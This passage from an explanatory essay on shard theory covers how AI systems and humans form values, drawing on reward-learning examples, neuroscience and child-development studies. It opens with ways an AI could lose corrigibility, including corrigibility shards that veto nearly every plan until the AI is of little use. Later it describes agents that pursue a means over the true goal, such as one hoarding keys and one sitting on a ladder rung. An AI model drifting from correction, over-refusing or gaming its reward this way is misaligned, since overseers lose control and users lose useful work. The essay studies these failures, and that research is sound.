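Kwa describes several ways an AI could lose corrigibility even after training had produced it. A shard that activates only on familiar observations may stay inactive in a new situation. A shard that does not defend its goals may have them overwritten, and one that stays simple while the others become more intelligent will lose influence. Conversely, if corrigibility shards veto every plan that might work against people, they may reject more and more of what a powerful planner proposes, until the AI is of little use.

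He also argues that shard theory has not removed an older problem. Two systems can behave identically throughout training and differently afterwards, so trainers who select only on behaviour cannot be sure which one they have. A January 2023 critique, *shard theory alignment requires magic*, similarly argues that proposals like the diamond plan leave important choices about training unexplained. "Magic" here refers to steps that nobody yet knows how to carry out.

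Turner objected most to Kwa's comparison with the usual approach, in which researchers first find an objective that captures what people want and then train an AI to pursue it. He thought the usual approach split one hard problem into two extremely hard ones, whereas shard theory worked with the way minds actually form values. Kwa accepted that this was reasonable from Turner's point of view, but kept the narrower claim that shard theory's version of the problem is not clearly easier if the usual approach is sound. Kwa's claim seems fair, because Turner's remedy for mistaken concepts relies on trainers thinking of the right contrasts.

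### When the reward mixes means with ends

An agent can come to value a means to its reward even if the reward is correct. Langosco and colleagues built a maze with keys and chests. The agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was most of the task. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, and it sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its on-screen inventory.

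The problem can be worse if the reward itself includes the means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows this with an example that has only three states. The agent gets a reward of 0 in the common state, −1 in the means state, and a large reward *M* in the goal state. From the common state, each attempt to reach the means state succeeds with a small probability ε. Once there, the agent can stay or move on to the goal state, which sends it back to the common state.

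Suppose ε is 1/100 and *M* is 1,000. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 999, or about 9.8 per step. Now suppose the designers mistakenly give the means a reward of 50 instead of −1. A full round then earns 1,050, or about 10.3 per step, while staying at the means earns 50 per step. An agent that maximizes the mistaken reward stays there forever. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result, even though the mistaken reward for the means was only a twentieth of the reward for the goal.

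Marklund and colleagues define the mixture precisely. A mistaken reward *r̂* conflates means and ends to degree β (beta) if, after shifting and rescaling,

*r̂* = (1 − β) × *r* + β × *V*

where *r* is the true reward and *V* is the forecast of reward to come. They prove that in their example any fixed amount of conflation, however slight, leads to the worst result if *M* is large enough and ε small enough. The proof covers only this example. They expect the same trouble wherever an agent can rarely return to the goal but can easily return to a state that leads to it.

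Such rewards arise easily when a system learns them from people's choices. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but be thinking of their health. A common method of learning rewards assumes that people compare only what they have already received, but they are often judging what will follow. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data of a certain kind, this method learns the forecast *V* as the reward. They cite an agent that trained on a learned reward in the game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there, because it received a high learned reward on the ladder and finishing the level would have ended the game.

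Their argument assumes that the agent finds the policy with the highest reward, which Turner denies for most real agents. His objection matters little here, because an agent can easily discover by chance that standing on a rung earns reward. Turner's own plan also begins by rewarding a means to an end, since approaching a diamond is only a step towards having more diamonds. Marklund and colleagues mention an earlier agent that received a reward for steering a bicycle closer to its goal and learned to circle the goal indefinitely.

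### Learning more without caring more

Suppose the jar robot from the evenly split case then reads everything people have written about caffeine and the heart. It would get better at predicting which cups would harm the grandfather and at telling decaf from regular. But if it gets no further rewards and its two weights stay equal, it will still take the wrong jar on half of the swapped mornings. Its new knowledge makes the "decaf" entry in its score more accurate but doesn't change that entry's weight. In a real network, learning to predict might shift such weights, but nothing ensures that the shift would be towards what the family wants.

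Knowledge does change the robot's behaviour if it helps the robot achieve something it already cares about. If the robot wants to please the family and learns that they want him to have decaf, it will take the decaf from whichever jar it is in. It then cares about his heart only as a means of pleasing them, and might stop choosing decaf if they stopped asking.

Engineers can also design training so that unrewarded experience affects what an agent pursues. *CoinRun* describes a second agent, trained with an algorithm built for this purpose, that kept learning in levels where the coin was placed randomly and the agent got no information about reward. The paper reports that this agent generalized to the correct goal.

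Shard theory therefore keeps Bensinger's distinction between knowing and caring, but without a written objective. The jar robot knows about the grandfather's heart in that it can predict what will harm him. Whether it cares depends on whether this concept, of all those it has learned, steers its choice of jar.

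## November 2022: the evidence from genes and brains

Researchers can find out what guides a coffee robot's behavior by swapping the jars and then rewarding it differently, but they may not run that experiment on a child. Evidence on whether shard theory is true of people therefore has to come from studies of twins, brain anatomy, and rats and mice.

### Three assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner's September 2022 essay makes three assumptions about the brain, which they consider fairly mainstream:

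1. The detailed wiring of the cortex starts out close to random, and a person learns it within a lifetime. Genes may still fix the large-scale layout. This is the hypothesis of *learning from scratch*.
2. The brain constantly predicts what it will sense and think next, and learns from its errors.
3. Circuits that genes build in the brainstem and midbrain give out reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it.

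Charles Foster wrote an appendix on the evidence. To support learning from scratch, he relies mostly on Steven Byrnes and adds that human babies stay helpless for a long time, which would be odd if genes had already wired up the cortex. A note in the essay also mentions that when experimenters rerouted signals from ferrets' eyes to the auditory cortex, it seemed to develop into visual cortex. To support prediction, Foster points out that many connections between neurons grow stronger when one cell fires just before another, so earlier activity comes to predict later activity. To support reinforcement, he cites the success of animal trainers and Wolfram Schultz's recordings of neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. These neurons fire more when a reward is better than predicted and less when it is worse, much like the advantage in the coffee robot's training.

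This is good evidence that the brain learns in both ways, but weaker evidence that it has no other source of values. The ferret experiments show that cortex can take on new functions, but not that its wiring began close to random. Pope also argued that the genome, with only about 3 billion base pairs, is far too small to list the brain's connections one by one. Turner objected that a short program can generate a much larger structure. The genome's size therefore rules out a separate instruction for every connection, but it doesn't rule out compact instructions for building a complicated circuit.

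### Whether genes can reach a learned concept

In July 2022, Turner had given a more specific reason to doubt that genes specify values directly. Engineers who want an AI to value trees cannot write a program before training that counts the trees in its world model, because they don't yet know which parts of the network will represent a tree. Turner argued that the same problem applies to genes and a concept such as death, which a child learns years after birth and which probably involves different neurons in different people.

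Genes can build a circuit that responds to the senses, because the nerves from the eyes and tongue are in predictable places. For example, a crude face detector connected to the retina could trigger reward. But Turner infers that genes cannot build a circuit that fires if and only if someone is thinking about death, their family or cheating on their partner.

He considered whether a concept might always form in the same place relative to other concepts. The concept of a person, for instance, might form just beyond the areas that recognize shapes. In people blind from birth, the brain's functional areas are arranged very differently, so a circuit that checked that place would not detect the concept. Yet blind people care about others as much as anyone does.

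Turner's conclusion leaves open two ways that genes might overcome the obstacle. They may use a method that AI researchers could copy, which would be excellent news for alignment, or one that researchers can't copy, perhaps because evolution had so many tries. Turner thought it more likely that genes do not directly access most learned concepts, and that simple circuits and learning together produce people's values.

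One reader replied that a circuit could pick out a concept by examples instead of by its location. Genes might encode a few compressed images of trees, and the grown brain could then connect the circuit to whichever neuron responded to them most strongly. For death, the examples might be whatever follows severe illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves other animals powerless. They would only have to fit death better than any other concept, not define it exactly. This also answers the case of blind people, since the circuit would find the concept wherever it had formed.

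Pope doubted that such examples would work for abstract ideas, which vary between cultures. He also noted that children often have to be told that death is bad and is not just a long sleep. People could come to fear death without a special circuit, because they can work out that dying would prevent nearly everything else they want. Turner granted that picking out concepts by examples was possible in principle, but gave only a 4 to 8 percent chance that such methods explain a significant part of human mental life.

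Another reader suggested that genes could build a circuit that stores the face a baby sees most and connects it to reward. Turner agreed that this was possible, but did not think the circuit would locate the child's concept of family. It might not need to, because reward at the sight of a mother's face could strengthen decisions that use the concept of family, just as sugar strengthened decisions that used the concept of juice.

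Turner has since become less confident. In August 2022 he put the chance that genes reach several interesting mental events at 3%, partly because of old research on chicks. An embryologist had traced their pecking, which looked innate, to movements they make inside the egg. In October 2024 he raised the figure to 30% because of *gradient routing*, a way of training networks that confines what they learn from chosen data to a chosen region. If genes can do something similar in the cortex, they could connect a circuit to roughly the right place.

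### Miller's figures on heritability

In the autumn of 2022, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller published a long critique of shard theory. He called it a relatively "Blank Slate" theory, in which genes specify a few crude rewards and experience shapes the rest. He objected that genetic differences explain much of the variation in people's values.

*Heritability* is the share of the differences in a trait, within a particular population, that goes with genetic differences:

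*h*² = variance from genetic differences / total variance

Researchers often estimate it from twins. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, a rough estimate is

*h*² = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

If scores on a political questionnaire correlated at 0.45 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal ones, heritability would be 2 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 0.40. Miller collected figures for a wide range of traits.

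| Trait | Heritability |
|---|---|
| Average of 17,804 human traits, from over 14 million twin pairs | 0.49 |
| Political values | About 0.40 |
| The five main personality traits | About 0.40 |
| Obesity | About 0.45 |
| Intelligence in infancy | About 0.20 |
| Intelligence in adulthood | About 0.80 |
| Average of behaviours in other animals | 0.24 |

Miller argued that if genes only set up a reward system before birth, heritability should fall as people accumulate experience. The heritability of intelligence instead rises steeply with age, and one study found that the heritability of helpful behaviour rises between ages two and seven. The evidence on personality is less clear, since Miller cites an analysis in which its heritability falls slightly with age.

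The charge surprised Pope. His rough guess was that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. Turner compared values with mathematical skill, which is heritable even though our ancestors had little use for it and genes presumably don't encode algebra. Genes might set how fast a brain region learns or how its neurons first connect, and these settings could make some people better at mathematics and others more cautious.

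Byrnes used reward to explain the rise with age. Suppose Alice's innate reward circuits would make authoritarian arguments appealing to her, but she has a sheltered childhood and never hears any. As an adult, she meets more people and reads more widely, so she is more likely to find views that suit her. Her genes then affect her politics more at forty than at ten, although she learned those politics from other people. Byrnes said he did not know what kind of reward circuit would do this.

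### What heritability can and cannot show

Suppose a child's liking for juice is the sum of two parts, one from the strength of an inherited sugar circuit and the other from how often the child has drunk juice. The two parts vary independently, with variances of 4 and 6. Heritability is 4/(4 + 6) = 0.4, although every child learned to like juice through reinforcement. If all the children attend nurseries that serve the same amount of juice, the second variance might fall to 1. Heritability would rise to 4/5 = 0.8 without any change in their genes or in how they learn.

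Low heritability would not show that people learn a trait, either. Genes build hands with five fingers, but accidents cause many of the differences in how many fingers people have.

The figures therefore refute the view that upbringing alone makes people's values differ, but Pope and Turner do not hold that view. The figures cannot show whether genes act through reward, learning speed or a circuit for a particular value. They also cannot support shard theory. Pope said that shard theory predicts no specific level of heritability and probably rules out only extreme genetic determinism, so almost any figure in Miller's list would have been compatible with it.

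Growing up in the same family has little effect on many traits, which is more awkward for the theory. If reinforcement builds values, one might expect parents who reward the same behaviour in all their children to make them more alike. A shard theorist can reply that siblings have different friends and experiences, and that the same praise may be more rewarding to one child than another. Byrnes adds that parents have no direct access to a child's reward circuits or thoughts, whereas AI trainers can choose every reward. This difference may be a good reason for optimism about AI, but it also makes child-rearing a poor example of how to instil a chosen value.

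Miller also cited brain scans that show genetic influences on wiring throughout the cortex. These don't contradict assumption 1, which concerns only local connections. Byrnes compared the cortex to an image-recognition network in which engineers decide which layers connect and then start the weights at random. He and Turner expect genes to influence the large-scale layout. To refute them, researchers would have to find that genes wire the local circuits for something like recognizing dogs before a child has seen any.

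Miller and Turner disagreed partly because they were asking different questions. Miller asked what a trait is for. He noted that jumping spiders have extra eyes that help them notice predators behind them, which protects them from death whether or not they have a concept of it. Turner agreed that evolution favoured people who avoid deadly situations, but he asked how genes build such a person. On that question, one participant contrasted the blink reflex, which babies have at birth, with the desire for dollar bills, which nobody is born with. Miller replied that biologists cannot fully explain how genes build a hand either, so difficulty in imagining how genes would encode a fear of death is no evidence that they don't. This is a fair objection to Turner's confidence, but it doesn't provide an alternative to his mechanism.

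### Byrnes's steering circuits

Shard theory took much of its neuroscience from Byrnes. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarizes his view that the brain consists of a learning subsystem and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which supplies goals and rewards. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, revised in January 2026, Byrnes puts more than 90% of the human brain in the learning subsystem, including the cortex. The rest is mainly the brainstem and the hypothalamus, which regulates hunger, thirst and other things.

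Byrnes thinks the innate circuits are more intricate than Pope and Turner imply by calling them "crude". He guesses that describing them would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. A person can like the Charles River without having a gene for it, though genes may affect how rewarding they find a view of water.

In his account, innate circuits can also respond to learned concepts. Part of the brain learns to predict innate signals, such as a salty taste, from whatever is active in the cortex. Genes can connect a circuit to this prediction in advance because its location is fixed, whichever concepts drive it. When a rat thinks of something that has usually come before salt, the steering circuits receive a prediction of salt and can reward or discourage the thought. This resembles the proposal to pick out concepts by examples,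 which here are the rat's own meals.

In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) found a similar division in recent atlases of the mouse brain. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain the greatest variety of neuron types, although the cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons. They propose that evolution enlarges the learning regions by copying the same units, much as engineers add weights to a network, and extends the steering regions by adding specialized cells. Even swallowing needs a circuit that coordinates dozens of muscles with breathing. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of steering cells can produce thirst, itch, nausea or the experience of being alone.

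Identical cells can still have carefully arranged connections, so a count of cell types cannot show whether the cortex starts out with random local wiring. The pattern fits the idea that one general learning method serves many purposes, but it fits badly with the idea that innate rewards are few and simple. Chen and Macosko count compassion and curiosity among the innate drives. If they are right, more of human kindness comes from evolved circuits, and a trainer who rewards an AI for helpful acts would supply less than a human child has from birth.

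Beren Millidge's *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), which he calls speculative, gives language a larger role. In his account, human values are mainly concepts that people learn without reward, mostly through language, and that take on good or bad associations. Simple reinforcement learning then helps bind these concepts to behaviour. A child could learn what people mean by fairness long before the concept much affects how she shares her toys. Values would then be built from knowledge, but the two would not have to form together.

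### Rats that learned a maze without food

Animal experiments can separate knowledge from reward more cleanly. In 1929, Hugh Blodgett ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with six junctions, each with a blind alley. One group found food at the end every day. A second group found none until the seventh day, and for the first six days ate in their home cages about two hours after each run. A third group first found food on the third day.

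As long as the rats found no food, they kept entering blind alleys and seemed to learn little. But right after their first meal in the maze, their errors fell sharply, and they soon did about as well as rats that had found food from the start. In "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men" (1948), the psychologist Edward Tolman concluded that the unfed rats had been building a map all along, which is called *latent learning*, and began to use it once they had a reason to hurry.

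Blodgett's result separates knowledge from reward. Pope and Turner would expect this, because they credit the world model mostly to prediction. The result fits less well with simple reinforcement. On the seventh day, a basic policy-gradient update would have strengthened every turn a rat took on the way to the food, including its turns into blind alleys. The rats instead became better at nearly every junction, which suggests they combined the one new fact that there was food at the end with what they already knew about the maze.

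Some psychologists objected that the unrewarded rats improved a little, and that being lifted out of the maze may have been rewarding. Tolman also described an experiment by Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt that is harder to explain this way. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a Y-shaped maze with water at the end of the right arm and food at the end of the left. Whichever arm a rat took, the experimenters then moved it to a cage with other rats, so any reward from company was the same on both sides. After seven days, the experimenters made some of the rats hungry and others thirsty. On the first test run, the hungry rats more often chose the food side and the thirsty rats the water side.

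### A disgusting cue that became attractive

Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge went further in 2013. They taught rats that when one metal lever came out of the wall, a solution about three times as salty as seawater would flow into their mouths. Another lever signalled sugar. The rats approached the sugar lever but shrank away from the salt lever. Robinson and Berridge then used drugs to deplete the rats of sodium, a state the rats had never been in.

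When the salt lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it and sniffed and gnawed it, much as they had the sugar lever. They had not yet tasted salt in their new state, and every earlier taste of the solution had been disgusting, so no pleasant experience of salt could have reinforced the approach.

A simple model shows what must have changed:

pull of the lever = need for salt × predicted salt

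Suppose the lever makes a rat predict salt with a strength of 0.9, and the rat's need for salt is −1 when its body has plenty of sodium and +1 when it has too little. The lever's pull then changes from −0.9 to +0.9 as soon as the need changes. A rat that had stored only how good the lever had been in the past would still have a pull of −0.9 until new experience changed it.

The experiment separates knowledge from value more sharply than Blodgett's did, because the rats' knowledge of what the lever predicted stayed the same while the lever's value reversed. This also counts against the fourth premise of the argument from the juice story, that only reinforcement gives a learner things to plan for. Byrnes had discussed the salt-starved rats before shard theory appeared, and his account easily explains their behavior: the steering circuits receive a forecast of salt and assign it a value based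 on the body's present needs.

A shard theorist could reply that salt hunger is an ancient drive, and that approaching a cue for food may be closer to an innate reflex than to a plan. Both points limit what the result shows about values such as friendship or honesty. But the rats' attraction to the lever was a value in the theory's broad sense, and no earlier reward could have produced it.

### Dopamine without reward value

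On the standard view, a burst of dopamine makes whatever came before it seem more valuable. In 2017, Melissa Sharpe and colleagues tested whether dopamine also helps animals learn facts that have no value to them. They began with a known effect called *blocking*. If a rat already knows that signal A predicts signal X, and then experiences A and C together before X, it learns little about C because A already led it to expect X.

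The researchers first taught rats that A led to X, without giving them food. They then presented A and C together, followed by X, and used light to activate the rats' dopamine neurons as X began. Later they paired X with food. When they finally presented C alone, the rats looked for food much more than they did for a comparison signal that had no dopamine burst. The rats had never received food after C, so they must have learned that C led to X and inferred that food would follow. In another experiment, the researchers silenced the same neurons between two neutral signals, and the rats failed to learn that one led to the other.

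In 2020, Sharpe and colleagues ran three further experiments that addressed the objection that the dopamine simply made C seem good. Signals followed by a burst of dopamine became associated with what came next, but did not become valuable in themselves.

These results suggest that the same dopamine system helps to build both knowledge and values, so the brain does not seem to keep prediction and reward as far apart as Pope and Turner do. But what the rats learned about C was still only a fact, and it affected their behaviour only after X had come to mean food.

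Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) identified a dopamine signal that strengthens behaviour without regard to its value. Mice heard a mixture of high and low tones and had to go left or right for a reward, depending on which tones were more common. In the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, dopamine tracked how far the movement differed from what the mouse usually did after that sound. A simple rule for such a signal would be

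new habit = old habit + 0.1 × (action − old habit)

Here the action is 1 if the mouse goes left after a given sound and 0 otherwise. Starting from 0, the habit reaches 0.65 after ten left turns in a row and 0.88 after twenty, whether or not the turns were rewarded.

Greenstreet and colleagues manipulated the signal and showed that it strengthens whichever action the mice repeatedly take after a sound. Their modelling and experiments indicated that the mice could not learn the rewarded choice from this signal alone and also needed the ordinary reward signal. Reward first makes the correct action more common, and repetition then makes it stable.

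This separates a habit from the reward that started it, but provides little evidence about knowledge of the world. It would help explain why Turner's imagined cake-shard keeps working after cake stops tasting good.

### Control from above

The 2024 review of shard theory from psychology and neuroscience argues that reward learning is only one of several systems that direct behaviour. In one experiment it describes, people searched for coloured circles, some of which earned them money. The colours that had earned money kept catching their attention, more strongly in people who released more dopamine. This is the kind of influence from past reward that shard theory predicts. But people can also direct their attention according to a goal, using a different brain network, and a loud noise or the smell of smoke can interrupt them. The review adds that people get most of the concepts behind their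 long-term plans from others, not from their own rewards.

Shard theory allows for top-down control, as when a dieter plans ahead to avoid the sweets aisle. The review questions how often such planning succeeds, because if it reliably did, people would not need diets and addiction would be rarer. It also objects that someone may reach for a juice box because of past reward without ever thinking about why, so reward can shape behaviour without using any concept of juice. The baby's first reflex in Pope and Turner's own story works this way, and the review suggests that much adult behaviour still does.

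## Studies of children since 1988: learning what is right and wanting to do it

In 1988, the psychologists Gertrud Nunner-Winkler and Beate Sodian told children between four and eight about a child who pushes another off a swing, and asked how the wrongdoer felt afterwards. Children of four or five already understand that such acts are wrong. Yet 74% of the four-year-olds expected the wrongdoer to feel good, compared with 40% of the six-year-olds and 10% of the eight-year-olds. Psychologists call this the *happy victimizer* pattern.

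If the answers show what children want, a child can know a moral rule for several years before she cares about it. Shard theory could accommodate this delay, since reinforcement may reach a concept late, but the delay would count against the juice story's claim that knowledge and values grow by turns. We would also expect the delay if children acquired moral knowledge and moral motivation through separate processes.

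### Why a wrongdoer might feel happy

Nunner-Winkler and Sodian (2020) point out in *Moral Emotions and Moral Motivation Beyond Childhood* that the four-year-olds had the idea of sympathy, because they expected a bystander to feel for the victim. But they seemed to judge the wrongdoer's feelings only by whether he had got what he wanted. Other researchers have repeated the result many times. In *Psychological processes in young bullies versus bully‐victims*, children called acts such as stealing chocolate or refusing to share a pencil "not okay" in 99% of their answers, but in 42% they said they themselves would feel good afterwards.

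Nunner-Winkler thinks that young children know the rules before they want to follow them. In *Prozesse moralischen Lernens und Entlernens* (2009), she argues against the classic models' view that morality develops as one uniform process. Other psychologists think the children find it hard to work out how a wrongdoer feels. A thief may be glad to have the chocolate and sorry for its owner, and children rarely understand such mixed feelings before about age eight. They may also need to understand that people can interpret the same situation differently and choose whether to act on a desire. Bryan Sokol found strong correlations between this understanding and children's answers about wrongdoers. Malti, Gasser and Gutzwiller-Helfenfinger found none in *Children's interpretive understanding, moral judgments, and emotion attributions* (2010).

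A child may also feel guilt before she can predict it. Nunner-Winkler and Sodian cite experiments in which two-year-olds showed guilt and became more helpful because of it. If so, a four-year-old who says a wrongdoer will feel happy already has the motive but hasn't yet learned to predict the feeling.

*The Relation of Moral Emotion Attributions to Prosocial and Antisocial Behavior* (Malti and Krettenauer, 2013) combined 42 studies with 8,009 participants aged 4 to 20 to find out what the answers measure. It reported the strength of each link as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Participants who expected wrongdoers to feel bad behaved somewhat better towards others (*d* = 0.26) and did less harm (*d* = 0.39). The link with harm was stronger when participants spoke about their own feelings (*d* = 0.49). These differences are modest.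 With a *d* of 0.39, a randomly chosen participant who expected bad feelings would be less harmful than a randomly chosen participant who did not about 61% of the time.

Malti and Krettenauer reasoned that the answers should not predict behaviour if they reflected only how well children understand emotions. If every child acquires moral motivation in the early school years, the answers should predict behaviour in childhood but not in adolescence. The answers predicted behaviour about equally well at every age, which suggests lasting differences between individuals more than a stage at which all children begin to care about doing what is right.

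A long-term study in Munich complicates even this. Nunner-Winkler followed about 200 children from the age of three or four, and their moral motivation at nine correlated at −0.21 with their moral motivation at eighteen. She measured it differently at the two ages, but the children who expected to feel guilty at nine did not tend to become more principled adults. Adults don't always outgrow the happy victimizer pattern either. Between 31% and 49% of 271 economics and business students gave happy victimizer answers to stories about business decisions, although the researchers did not check whether the students accepted the rules. The happy victimizer studies are therefore good evidence that children can state a rule long before they connect it with a wrongdoer's feelings, but they don't reliably show when children start to care.

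### Four stickers

More direct evidence comes from what children do with something they want. For *I Should but I Won't*, Smith, Blake and Harris (2013) gave children at a Boston museum four scented stickers each. Some could put any number into an envelope for another child, whom they would never meet. Others said how many they *should* give. In a second study, the researchers asked children to predict how many they *would* give. The table shows the averages, each from a different group of 11 to 30 children.

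| Age | Should give | Would give | Gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 1.76 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 5–6 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 1.15 |
| 7–8 | 2.00 | 2.09 | 1.71 |

Children of every age thought they should give about half, and when explaining why, the youngest usually said it was fair or kind. But only the oldest did give about half. Seventy percent of the three- and four-year-olds gave less than they said another child should, compared with 24% of the seven- and eight-year-olds.

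Smith and colleagues ruled out several explanations. The younger children did not think the rule applied only to others or expect others to be selfish. Weak willpower does not explain the gap well, because children who were better at holding back an automatic response, such as saying "day" to a picture of the sun, did not share more once the researchers controlled for age. The younger children also predicted that they would fall short, so they were not planning to be fair and then giving in to temptation.

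This looks like a child who knows a standard and does not care about it. But a weak value would produce the same choices. Suppose a child gets a satisfaction of 1 from each sticker she keeps and an extra satisfaction *f* from an equal split:

keeping all four = 4  splitting equally = 2 + *f*

She splits equally only if *f* is greater than 2. If she is dividing stickers between two dolls, she loses nothing by splitting equally, so she will do it if *f* is above 0. In most of the cultures compared in one study, three-year-olds did split equally when they stood to gain nothing, and hoarded when sharing would leave them with less. A child with an *f* of 0.5 would behave this way, because her idea of fairness influences her decisions but is weaker than her liking for stickers.

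Smith and colleagues likewise conclude that children give the rule more weight as they get older. According to shard theory, the weight would grow as other children's smiles, or the pleasure of playing together, rewarded decisions the child made while thinking about fairness. The experiment did not measure these past rewards, and growing sympathy or better reasoning could also raise *f*. The sticker results fit shard theory and separate development about equally well, but they conflict with any view that a child who understands fairness will automatically act on it.

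The researchers also asked the children why they had shared. References to fairness or kindness rose from 20% of usable answers among three- and four-year-olds to 81% among seven- and eight-year-olds, and the type of reason children gave statistically accounted for the whole effect of age on sharing. Smith and colleagues infer that older children share more because they increasingly apply the standard to themselves. However, the children gave their reasons after sharing, so their answers may describe their choices without explaining them. For example, a child who has just given away two of her four stickers can hardly say that she wanted to keep them all.

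### Helping in the second year

Toddlers seem to want to help long before anyone could teach them a theory of fairness. In 2006, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello had an adult drop a clothes peg out of reach or struggle with a cupboard door while holding a pile of books. Of 24 children aged eighteen months, 22 helped at least once, without praise or reward. Three human-raised chimpanzees also handed over out-of-reach objects, but did not help reliably in more complicated situations.

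The adult's approval does not seem to be toddlers' immediate motive for helping. *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016) reports that toddlers help whether or not anyone is watching and whether or not the recipient thanks them. Children of about two will even fix a problem the adult has not noticed. *The roots of human altruism* (2008) concludes from such evidence that infants are naturally altruistic and that social feedback becomes important later.

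Shard theory does not require a reward during the experiment. By eighteen months, a child has handed her parents hundreds of objects and received hundreds of smiles, and a habit built by those smiles would continue without them. Genes may also make it rewarding to see someone reach a goal, so that each success at helping would reinforce more helping. Still, the results are hard to explain with purely self-interested rewards such as sugar, and they show that children have at least one morally useful motive before they can explain any rule that requires it.

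The evidence from younger babies once seemed even more striking. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden shape with eyes that tried to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the researchers then offered the infants both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. If six-month-olds can tell helpful characters from unhelpful ones and prefer the helpful ones, they already have something like a moral preference. That would count against Pope and Turner's inference that babies have no durable values before they have a first world model.

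*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* offered a simpler explanation. The climber bounced happily at the top of the hill after the helper pushed it up, so infants might just have liked whichever character was paired with the bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, compared the bouncing with social cues and argued that infants' choices depended on whether the climber looked towards its goal. But other laboratories had trouble reproducing the effect. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, twice failed to replicate the result of a related puppet show, in which 75% of nine-month-olds had chosen the helper. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, had detailed advice from Hamlin, but only 16 of their 32 infants reached for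 the helper.

The largest test came from ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories. In *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers*, Kelsey Lucca and colleagues tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months in 37 laboratories and kept 567 in the analysis. Only 49.34% preferred the helper to the hinderer, about what random choice would produce.

Hamlin's group has since reported a positive result using a different method. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, showed infants online videos in which one rabbit puppet returned a bear's ball and another ran off with it. Afterwards, 22 of 24 infants looked longer at the helpful rabbit, for an average of 10.1 seconds against 6.6. The preference was doubtful when one rabbit acted out of character in the last of its five appearances, with only 27 of 48 infants looking longer at the more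 helpful rabbit. When the odd act came first, the infants showed no reliable preference. Woo and colleagues point out that pooled estimates from the whole literature, including the failures, still show a preference for the helper.

Given the size of the ManyBabies study, the 2007 result should not be given much weight. Even a reliable preference for helpful puppets would not show that infants care about helping, since a baby could like looking at them without wanting to help. Toddlers' own helping is better evidence of early motivation.

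### Toys, praise and conscience

Reinforcement is the part of shard theory that experimenters can manipulate in children, at least on a small scale. In *Extrinsic rewards undermine altruistic tendencies in 20-month-olds*, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) gave one group of infants a material reward whenever they helped, praised a second group, and gave a third neither. When the rewards stopped, infants who had received them helped less than those in the other two groups. Warneken and Tomasello conclude that even when children first begin to help, they want to do it for its own sake, and that material rewards can weaken that desire.

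Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2016), in *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds*, found a similar effect in 96 older children. Children who had been rewarded for sharing equally were later less willing to share when it meant giving something up than those who had received praise or nothing. Much weaker evidence against this effect comes from a student thesis, *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas* (2024), in which none of the rewarded four-year-olds stopped helping when the rewards ended.

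On the crudest reading of reinforcement, rewarding an act should make it more common, so these results look like a refutation. Shard theory's partial answer is that a child who hands over a pencil while thinking about the toy she will get learns to pursue toys, and this habit no longer leads her to help once the toys stop. But that would only explain a return to the level of children who never got a toy, and the rewarded children helped less than those children did.

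Disappointment may be the missing step. Suppose helping gives a child an inner reward of 1 and the toy adds 2. After a few toys she expects 3. The first time she helps and gets no toy, the advantage of helping is 1 − 3 = −2, so a policy-gradient update makes helping less likely. For a child who expects 1 and gets 1, the advantage is 0 and nothing changes. If disappointment is the cause, the rewarded children should at first help as readily as the others, then less with each missing toy. If the toys have instead changed the children's reason for helping, they should help less as soon as they see that no toy is on offer. Comparing how often the children help at their first chance without a toy and at later ones would help separate the two explanations.

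Encouragement seems to work differently from material rewards. In 2017, Audun Dahl and colleagues gave 69 infants aged 13 to 18 months simple chances to help, and encouraged and praised half of them. Among those under fifteen months, the encouraged infants helped about twice as often as the others, and kept helping more for several trials after the encouragement stopped. Encouragement made no difference among the older infants. This is some of the best developmental evidence for shard theory, because a lasting tendency followed social reward. The result also weakens the argument that toddlers' helping must be innate because it needs no reward at eighteen months. However, encouragement also tells an infant what the adult wants, so the experiment cannot show that the reward, rather than this information, caused the increase in helping.

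The psychologist Grazyna Kochanska studied how such tendencies become a conscience. In her experiments, a mother forbade her toddler to touch some attractive toys and then left the room, while researchers watched through a one-way mirror. This resembles the test of the coffee robot in which nobody checks the jars. Children who followed instructions eagerly were more likely to keep the rule when alone than those who followed them only with constant reminders.

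Kochanska followed children from toddlerhood to about age five and found that gentle discipline predicted a stronger conscience later in fearful children but made little difference for fearless ones. For fearless children, a secure and responsive relationship with the mother mattered instead. Shard theorists could explain this by what the child is thinking about at the time. Harsh discipline may make a fearful child think mostly about her mother's anger, so she learns to avoid the anger. A fearless child barely notices the discipline but enjoys pleasing a mother she likes.

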